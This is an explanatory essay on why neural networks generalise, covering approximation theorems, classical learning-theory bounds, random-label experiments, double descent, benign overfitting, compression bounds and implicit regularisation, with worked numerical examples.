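# Why neural networks work on real data: what theory explains and what it does not

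## What do we know about a neural network, and what can we not predict?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, in a process called training. A network might take a photograph and output the probability that it shows a dog, or take the opening of a sentence and output a probability for each word that could come next. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple mathematical unit. Networks took over much of machine learning after 2012, when a network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in a yearly image-recognition contest. Chatbots, image generators and many of the newest weather forecasting systems now rely on neural networks.

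In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) recall an early consensus among their fellow mathematicians that nobody understood why deep learning worked so well, and that there were several mathematical reasons to expect it to fail. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every parameter and every intermediate value at every step of training. They think networks are hard to explain because a great many numbers all affect one another and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Researchers can therefore record all of this and still be unable to predict, before training a network, how well it will do on a given kind of real data.

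### A network small enough to work by hand

A network alternates two operations. It multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, usually adding a further list of numbers (the biases), and then it applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With one intermediate, or "hidden", layer the whole function is

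h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), f(x) = W₂h + b₂,

where x is the input, the entries of h are the hidden units, and the parameters are the entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. A deeper network repeats the first line several times before the last.

The nonlinear function is essential. Without it, two layers compute f(x) = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one matrix and one bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the same calculation repeats through every layer, so a hundred layers could represent only what a single layer can.

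A network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases has six parameters. Suppose the rows of W₁ are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.25), and W₂ is (0.5, 1). The input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 3. The forward pass calculates the output from the input. The first hidden unit receives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The second receives −1 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1.

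The loss measures how wrong the output is. Under squared error it is (1 − 3)² = 4. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which computes how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These rates come from the chain rule of calculus. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, and the output changes with the first entry of W₂ at a rate equal to the first hidden unit, 2, so the rate for that parameter is −4 × 2 = −8. The rates for the other five parameters are computed the same way. Each parameter's new value is its old value minus its rate times a step size of 0.05.

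| Parameter | Before | Rate of change of loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁, first row, first entry | 1 | −2 | 1.1 |
| W₁, first row, second entry | 0.5 | −4 | 0.7 |
| W₁, second row, first entry | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| W₁, second row, second entry | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| W₂, first entry | 0.5 | −8 | 0.9 |
| W₂, second entry | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second hidden unit outputs zero for this input, and small changes to its parameters have no effect, so the step leaves them unchanged. A new forward pass gives 1.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.5 in the first hidden unit, an output of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 and a loss of 0.5625, down from 4. With the same rates of change, a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.05 would give an output of 8.4 and raise the loss to 29.16, because the rates describe how the loss changes only near the current parameters.

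Training a large language model uses the same calculation, but with billions of parameters, thousands of examples at a time and a somewhat more complicated rule for each step.

### What a perfect predictor would output

Researchers train a network to use it on examples whose answers they do not already know. They therefore split the examples they have into training data, which they use to set the parameters, and test data, which they hold back until the end. The average loss is called the training error on the first set and the test error on the second. A network generalises if it does well on the held-back data, and the generalisation gap is the amount by which its error on new data exceeds its training error. The usual mathematical idealisation treats both sets as independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, so the test error estimates the average loss over that whole distribution.

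That average usually can't reach zero, because the same input can have different outcomes. Suppose that 70% of mornings with identical weather readings lead to a dry day and 30% lead to 10 mm of rain. The best output then depends on the loss.

Under squared error it is the conditional mean, the average outcome given the input. To prove this, fix an input x, write m for the mean of the outcome Y given x, and let p be any prediction. Then

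E[(Y − p)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + 2(m − p) E[Y − m | x] + (m − p)²

= Var(Y | x) + (m − p)², because E[Y − m | x] = 0.

Only the (m − p)² term depends on the prediction, and it is zero exactly when p = m. In the rain example, the best prediction is 3 mm, even though that amount never falls. Its expected loss is 21, compared with 30 for predicting a dry day, the most likely outcome. No predictor using those readings can get below 21, because that is the variance of the rainfall given the readings.

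When the outcome is one of several categories, such as the next word, the network outputs a probability for each, and the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to whatever actually happened. Write qᵢ for the true probabilities given the input and pᵢ for the network's. The expected loss splits in two:

−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

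The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcome, which no network can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. (This follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1.) The predictor with the lowest expected cross-entropy therefore outputs the true conditional distribution. For the mornings above, a forecast of 70% dry and 30% wet has an expected loss of 0.61, and an overconfident forecast of 90% and 10% has an expected loss of 0.76.

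The choice of loss therefore determines what a network is trained to predict. Squared error trains it to predict a single average, which may resemble no real outcome, so an oversmooth forecast or a blurred picture can be the right answer to a squared-error problem. With cross-entropy, the network learns a probability for each possible outcome, and one can use these probabilities to draw outcomes that look real.

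*Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves that a trained classifier recovers the true probabilities if the network can represent them and its parameters achieve the lowest possible loss averaged over the whole distribution. Actual training uses only a finite sample. If each input occurs once in that sample, the network with the lowest training loss repeats the recorded outcome for every input, such as 10 mm of rain for one morning and none for another, even though those outcomes were partly due to chance. That network fits the training data perfectly but does not recover the true probabilities.

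### Universal approximation and its limits

In one sense, mathematicians have settled whether a network can represent the perfect predictor. By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous target function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output stays within ε of the target everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved the best-known version in 1989 for networks with S-shaped nonlinear functions, and later work extended it to every continuous function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU.

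The reason is easy to see with one input. Zhao uses hidden units that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a weighted sum of them is a staircase. If the target changes by at most ρ per unit of input, steps of width ε/ρ keep the staircase within ε of it. For example, approximating a target with a slope of at most 2 to within 0.01 on the interval from 0 to 1 takes about 200 hidden units this way.

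The size of the network needed to approximate a target function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the standard illustration of a grid with a spacing of 0.01, which needs 100 points on an interval and 10¹⁰ in a five-dimensional cube. Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. They add that exponential growth is unavoidable if we assume only that the target has ordinary smoothness. Better rates require stronger assumptions. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that n hidden units suffice for a root-mean-square error of order 1/√n if the target has little enough fine oscillation, meaning that the integral of |ω| times the size of its Fourier transform at frequency ω is finite. Whether a network of reasonable size exists therefore depends partly on the target, and thus on the world that produced the data.

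Even when the network is a reasonable size, the theorem falls well short of explaining why networks work. Cybenko's proof assumes that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction. It doesn't give the parameters or the number of units, and it doesn't involve training data. Polynomials have the same approximation property, as Zhao notes, but people don't use them to build chatbots. Petersen and Zech show that, with a specially constructed nonlinear function, a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy, and they take this as a warning against reading too much into universality. Bandeira and colleagues conclude that universal approximation "sheds little light on the success of deep learning".

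A worse difficulty is that the universal approximation theorem also guarantees that some networks match the training data closely and are wildly wrong everywhere else, because a family of functions flexible enough to come close to any target can come close to functions that behave this way.

### Three separate questions

Theorists divide the subject into three questions, which correspond to the conditions for a perfect predictor: whether some network of practical size can represent a good answer, whether gradient descent finds it, and whether the trained network also does well on new data. Zhao stresses that the answer to all three must be yes at once, because a good network is useless if training never reaches it, and so is a network that fits only its training examples.

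Practitioners can partly tell the failures apart. If the training error is well above the noise in the outcomes, either the network is too limited or training has not found good parameters. If the training error is low but the test error is high, the network has failed to generalise.

Each question remains open in the cases that matter most. On representation, theory does not explain how networks of practical size handle inputs with thousands of dimensions, because the general estimates of the size needed are hopelessly large there. On training, the known guarantees that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss typically require a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, and a network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum where the loss is still high, and Petersen and Zech ask why its results are nonetheless so often good. On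 generalisation, the classical guarantees weaken as the number of parameters grows, and they no longer guarantee anything useful for overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Many successful networks are overparameterised.

### Noise, order and English text

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, told the physicist Brian Keating in a December 2025 podcast interview, Into the Impossible's *Terry Tao*, that an undergraduate could understand the mathematics needed to train and run a large language model, which is matrix multiplication and a little calculus. It surprised him that the models do very well at some tasks and badly at others, and that there are no good rules, even rough ones, for predicting which, so people have to try a task to find out.

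Tao traced part of the difficulty to the data. Any data can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Probability theory handles completely random strings well, and highly regular ones, such as 101010 repeated, are also easy. English text lies in between because it is only partly predictable, and Tao said that "we don't have good mathematics for partially structured objects". He compared this with physics, which has good theories of single atoms and of matter averaged into a continuum, but much less theory for intermediate structures such as living cells.

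For fair coin flips, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is ln 2, about 0.69 per flip, whatever the size of the network. For the alternating string, it is zero once the pattern has started. For English, the best predictor is still the true distribution of the next word given all the words before it, but no one can write that distribution down, so no one can calculate the lowest achievable loss or how many examples a network would need to come near it.

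Tao's informal remark about rules of thumb is too strong if applied to everything. The average loss of language models falls as their size and training data increase, along curves regular enough for companies to use in planning. But Tao was talking about which particular tasks a model will master, and we can't predict that from an average over all text.

### What would count as an explanation

Predicting the result of an experiment tests a theory more strictly than explaining a network's success afterwards, when reasons are easy to find. The theorist calculates the test error or some other measurable quantity from the data, the network and the training rule, then trains the network and compares the prediction with the result. Simon and colleagues apply this standard in their programme for a "mechanics" of learning, which calls for quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can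 check.

A prediction can be correct without being an explanation. The arithmetic for the six-parameter network gave the new loss exactly, but only by carrying out the training step, and doing the same for a billion parameters would mean running the experiment. An explanation has to be shorter than the training run it describes. Extending a curve through the results of small networks may well predict the error of a larger one, but it doesn't explain the curve's shape. A guarantee that a classifier will be wrong at most 100% of the time is always true, but it doesn't explain any experiment's result.

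Calculations that do pass are easiest to find in simplified models. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024), for example, analyses networks without the nonlinear function. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix can, but its output depends on products of parameters, which makes its training complicated enough to be worth studying. A theorem about such a network is certain, but we have to measure whether a network trained on photographs or English behaves the same way.

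## Why did classical learning theory expect large networks to fail?

Statistical learning theory, which grew out of a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, gives upper limits on the generalisation gap that hold whatever process produced the data. These classical guarantees become useless for overparameterised networks because they depend on how large a set of functions the learner can choose from. Many statisticians expected a network with so much choice to memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones.

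### Counting the functions a network could compute

If a classifier is fixed before anyone sees the data, its error rate on n random examples is an average of n independent zeros and ones, with the true error rate as its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

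A trained network is different because training selects it for doing well on these same examples. If you flip 1,000 coins ten times each, there is a 62% chance that at least one lands heads every time, even if all of them are fair.

The classical remedy is to require the guarantee for every candidate at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could return and |H| their number. The probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

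gap ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 15. Theorists call such a bound "vacuous" because no error rate exceeds 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples. If instead every classifier in H can be described in 8,000 bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, the bound falls to about 0.24. A classifier from this set that makes no training errors will then be right on at least 76% of new examples.

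Counting settings is crude, since many settings compute the same function, and it fails altogether if parameters can be any real number. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension counts labellings instead. It is the largest number of points for which some arrangement of the points allows H to produce every possible two-way labelling. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in every way but can't do this for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs. It attaches a random sign σᵢ = ±1 to each one and measures how well the best function in H can match the signs, on average:

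R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For functions with outputs of ±1, a value near 0 means H can't fit noise, and a value of 1 means it fits noise perfectly. Both quantities replace ln|H| in bounds of the same kind.

Neither is simply a count of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For ordinary networks, though, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. They also point out that the theorems never strictly predicted failure. They give conditions for a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, and a network without this guarantee may still do well on particular data. People expected failure because they had learned from statistical practice that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models become more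 flexible, and that a model with no training error has fitted the noise.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this expectation by training networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

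| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

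Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images, about chance level.

These results rule out any explanation that applies equally to the true and the random labels. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are properties of the whole family of networks and don't depend on the labels. Since the networks fit random labels almost perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and the resulting bound is vacuous. Uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the predictions, also fails because it is a property of the training algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels. We also can't assume that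 training reaches only a small, simple subset of the possible networks, because the same training procedure reached networks that fit random labels.

The experiments also count against explicit regularisation as the explanation for generalisation. Explicit regularisation means deliberate measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights (weight decay), randomly switching off units (dropout) or training on altered copies of the images. Removing these measures lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet, so they help, but the networks still generalise without them. They also do not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit them with weight decay.

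Explanations that depend on the labels, or on the particular network that training finds, survive the test.

### Does restricting the set of networks help?

Theorists next tried bounds based on the size of the trained weights, or on how far the weights had moved during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated several of these bounds on networks trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell as m^−0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further. These networks were trained with a batch size of one, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

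They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest useful set of classifiers. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number of noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label, u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and m is the number of training examples. The noise part is random, with a squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent through the data, starting from zero weights, gives a linear classifier with signal weights 2mu. Its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its example's label.

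For every input, the signal contributes 2m × 2 × (1/m) = 4 in favour of the correct label. On a training example, the example's own noise adds about 32 more. On a new example, the noise is almost perpendicular to everything in the training set and contributes little, so the classifier is nearly always right. Reversing the noise part of every training example while keeping the labels changes each score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

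This reversed dataset is as probable as the original, so a bound can't exclude it as an unlikely sample. Uniform convergence needs every classifier in the set to have similar error on a typical dataset and on new data. Here one classifier has a test error below a small ε and an error of 1 on a typical dataset, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the set contains only classifiers that training returns and that generalise well.

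Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network had low test error, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it misclassified every moved point. Their argument applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and it does not settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

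Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the direct approach fails and apply uniform convergence to a substitute predictor instead. The gap of the trained predictor is the sum of

- the difference between the trained predictor's and the substitute's error on new data,
- the substitute's own gap, and
- the difference between the substitute's and the trained predictor's training error.

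In linear regression, their substitute is the predictor that the same procedure would learn from labels with the noise removed. They prove that its gap shrinks uniformly, and bound the other terms separately. This makes the classical method useful again, but only inside a proof. Nobody can remove the unknown noise from real labels, so the decomposition doesn't give a numerical bound for a network trained on photographs. The proof also needs a separate argument to show that fitting the noise did little harm.

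### Why test error can rise and then fall

Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out when fitting noise does harm. Suppose there are n examples with d features each, X is the n × d matrix of features, and the labels are y = Xβ plus noise of variance σ².

When the number of coefficients d reaches the number of training examples n, exactly one set of coefficients generally fits every example, noise included. The training examples then tend to barely differ in some direction, which gives the data matrix X a small singular value. If that value is 0.01, fitting one unit of noise in this direction takes a coefficient of 100, and predictions are far off for new inputs that vary more in this direction.

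When d exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Each extra feature adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to XXᵀ, so the eigenvalues of XXᵀ can't fall, and fitting the same labels never requires a larger sum of squares. The solution spreads the noise over many features instead of concentrating it in one weak direction.

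If the features are independent standard normal variables, the noise adds an average of σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the test error when d < n − 1, and σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d > n + 1. For 100 examples this gives:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, in units of σ² | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this shape "double descent". The curve follows the familiar U shape, then falls a second time once the model can fit all its training data. The paper showed this for neural networks and for older methods such as random forests. The effect is older than the name, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989.

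Test error can still be high after it falls from its peak. With 1,000 equally variable features and 100 examples, noise adds little error, but the minimum-norm solution misses 90% of the signal's variance on average. Interpolation can be nearly optimal only if the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

### What makes overfitting benign

Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out the conditions in 2019 and called the result benign overfitting. List the variances of the data along its principal directions in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which is the spectrum of the data. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions to set aside so that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. The effective number of remaining directions is

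R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

In Negrea and colleagues' statement of the theorem, the minimum-norm solution's test error approaches σ², the lowest possible, if the data have far fewer strong directions than examples (k/n goes to zero), far more weak directions than examples (n/R goes to zero), and a total variance that is small compared with nλ₁. The noise must also have mean zero given the inputs and not produce extreme values too often.

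Suppose 1,000 examples have ten strong directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and a million weak directions of variance 0.00001. The weak parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so each example has a direction almost to itself, along which the solution can fit that example's noise. A new input has hardly any component along these directions. In the strong directions, the solution behaves like least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients, shrinking them by about 1%. Noise adds roughly (10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000)σ² = 0.011σ² to the test error, even though the solution fits every noisy label exactly. If each variance were half the one before, there would be no such large set of weak directions, and fitting the noise would harm predictions on new inputs.

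In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the learned function as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. They derive this for regression and for networks that behave as if they were linear in their parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture something similar for deep networks in general, but nobody has proved it for networks that learn their own features.

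Benign overfitting also shows why a bound on the gap is the wrong target for noisy data. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that if the best possible classifier has an error rate of q, a classifier with no training error has a gap of at least q. A valid bound therefore can't fall below q, however much data there is.

### Bounds from short descriptions

The counting bound treats all candidates alike. A small change removes this restriction. Before seeing the data, give each classifier h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share δP(h) of the total failure probability. The same steps as before give

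gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Equal weights reproduce the earlier formula. If the weight is instead 2^(−L), where L is the length of h's description in bits, the set can include enormous networks that fit any noise, and the bound depends only on how far we can compress the trained network. In practice, researchers compress a trained network and measure the file size.

This bound passes the random-label test. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes carry about 166,000 bits of information, so even given the images, a network that reproduces all the labels can almost never be described in fewer bits. The formula then gives at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description.

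PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the single classifier with a probability distribution Q over classifiers, and ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P. The divergence is often smaller, because a weight that works equally well anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 doesn't need to be specified to 32 bits of precision. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised networks on MNIST, though the bounds were vacuous when the labels were noisy. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that these bounds applied to networks with randomised weights, which Dziugaite and Roy had optimised further, and not to the original networks.

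Later bounds cover ordinary trained networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception, a different network, had measured errors of 11% to 14%. Under the simple formula above, a network with no training errors gets a bound of 16.6% only if it can be described in at most about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Sharper formulas allow longer descriptions.

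Lotfi, Marc Finzi and others have since extended the method to language models with billions of parameters. To do this, they had to handle a loss with no upper limit and tokens that depend on one another. Wilson says the bounds of Finzi and colleagues (2025) follow the empirical law for how a language model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. But "non-vacuous" is a low standard for such models, since a bound only has to guarantee performance slightly better than random guessing.

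We can compute a compression bound on a network's test error only after training, because the compressed size depends on the weights that training produces.

### Two proposals from 2026

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure the complexity of the trained network by its internal features. For each layer they compute an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the layer's inputs vary appreciably. For fully connected networks they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the generalisation gap is at most

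√[(1/n) Σ (width in + width out) × effective dimension],

where the sum runs over the layers. This form of the bound has a catch. Their unconditional theorem uses features of the unknown population as well as the training data. To compute the bound from training data alone, one must assume that the two sets of features occupy nearly the same directions, and Li and Xu leave the proof of this condition as an open problem.

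In the experiments, the measure of complexity fell as networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet (a widely used image network) trained on CIFAR-10 had effective dimensions close to zero. This would help explain why bigger networks don't overfit more, but the bound can still be too large to be useful even when effective dimensions are small. A layer with 1,000 units on each side and an effective dimension of 10 adds 20,000 to the sum. With 50,000 examples, that layer alone gives a bound of 0.63 before any constants.

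In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) follow the network's outputs during training instead of bounding the gap between training and test error in advance. They split the possible changes in the training outputs into a "signal channel", where training has reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it has not. They prove that errors left in the reservoir have no effect on any test prediction. They also prove that, for squared loss and gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, a fixed matrix converts the total change in the training outputs exactly into the change in the test outputs, even when the network's features change substantially. The proofs assume that the outputs are twice differentiable in the parameters, which isn't strictly true of ReLU networks.

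In one experiment, the predicted and actual changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. This supports the calculation, but the matrix comes from the training run itself, so the predictions were not made before training.

The reservoir also can't account for the networks in the random-label experiments. By definition it holds errors that training has not removed, and a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no such errors. The explanation for these networks must come from the signal channel, where Litman and Guo argue that real patterns push the parameters consistently in one direction while the noise in small batches largely cancels out. Their argument needs the extra assumption that changing a few examples hardly alters the relevant gradients.

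### Is any of this special to neural networks?

Wilson argues that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent are neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 whose coefficients are penalised more heavily for higher powers of x. It fits a straight line when the data are linear and uses higher powers only when the data require them, yet it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels. It fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the share of random labels grows. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible set of functions with a preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Compression bounds, which use decades-old mathematics, turn this preference into a guarantee about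 generalisation.

He is right that these behaviours occur elsewhere and that the older bounds accommodate them, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object to inferring that a simple function will generalise well. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and a compression bound is tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. Zhang and colleagues had already found a related problem with minimum-norm solutions on MNIST. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. The two norms were for different sets of features, so the smaller norm did not identify the better predictor.

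Wilson designed the penalty on his polynomial to favor low powers. Ordinary networks have no such penalty built in, and he says it is an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward compressible solutions. He also finds it unclear why networks learn so efficiently which inputs to treat as similar, such as two photographs of faces turned at the same angle whose pixels have little in common.

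## Of all the networks that fit the data, why does training find one that generalises?

An overparameterised network can fit its training data in many ways, and only some of them carry over to new data. Training usually finds one of these good fits, even though bad fits have equally low training loss. Theorists have two main explanations. The first is the optimiser, the rule that changes the parameters. Gradient descent favours some solutions over others, an effect called implicit regularisation because the loss has no explicit term for it. The second is the design of the network. If good solutions fill far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones, almost any method that fits the data will reach a good one.

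### Which solutions gradient descent favours

A linear model with two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5, fits the data exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights do this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its rates of change for the two weights are 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) and 4(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5). The second is always twice the first, so every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0), they can move only along the line (t, 2t). The only exact fit on that line is (1, 2), because t + 4t = 5 gives t = 1.

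The minimum-norm solution is (1, 2). All the others have the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1), and because these two vectors are perpendicular, the sum of the squared weights is 5 + 5s². With more examples, each step is a combination of the training inputs, and only one exact fit is such a combination.

The result depends on the starting point, since gradient descent from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1). It also depends on how we write the model, even with the same data and optimiser. Suppose we replace w₁ by u₁² and w₂ by u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ instead. With very small steps, each w now grows at a rate proportional to its own size as well as to its input, so w₂ soon becomes much larger than w₁. If w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.000001, training ends near (0.0016, 2.4992). That is close to (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which gives the first input no weight.

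Classification is different because cross-entropy has no minimum. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights raises the probability it assigns to each correct label and lowers the loss again, so the weights grow without limit. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because a correctly classified example with score m contributes about e^(−m) to the loss. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so the examples nearest the boundary soon determine almost every step.

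In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, such as ReLU networks without biases. They proved that the direction of the parameters approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but these points need not have the largest possible margin.

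These theorems identify the solution that training approaches but don't guarantee that it does well on new data. A small norm or a wide margin helps only if it suits the data, as Zhang and colleagues showed by comparing minimum-norm solutions on MNIST.

### Flat and sharp minima

In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The noise in these estimates may push the parameters out of some solutions more easily than others.

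Theorists define the sharpness of a minimum as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Moving the parameters a small distance r away from the minimum raises the loss by at most about half the sharpness times r². According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, minima with low sharpness generalise better, and the noise in SGD steers training towards them.

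There is some evidence that flatter minima generalise better. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that large batches, which make the steps less noisy, led to minima 11.8 times as sharp as small batches did, and generalised worse by 1.61 percentage points. But batch size affects much else about training, so this doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

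Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017, that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function the network computes. Consider a network that computes a × ReLU(b × x), trained on one example with input 1 and answer 1. Its loss is (ab − 1)² when a and b are positive, and the sharpness is 2(a² + b²) wherever ab = 1. This is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. These two networks have the same test error because they give the same output for every input, even though one is about 50 times as sharp as the other.

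Sharpness alone therefore can't explain generalisation. It could still help predict which of the solutions that training reaches will generalise, because gradient descent doesn't move freely between rescaled copies of a network. In this example, very small steps keep a² − b² constant, so a network that starts with a = b never reaches (10, 0.1).

Even the flattest solution can fail to generalise. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has to learn whether two of its inputs, each ±1, are different. If the hidden units have no biases, all the flattest solutions provably generalise, but with biases, at least one flattest solution fails on every unseen input.

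### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

Flatness also suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on the optimiser. A flat minimum has more room around it, and small differences in width multiply across dimensions. A region that is 10% wider than another in each of 10,000 directions has about 10⁴¹⁴ times the volume.

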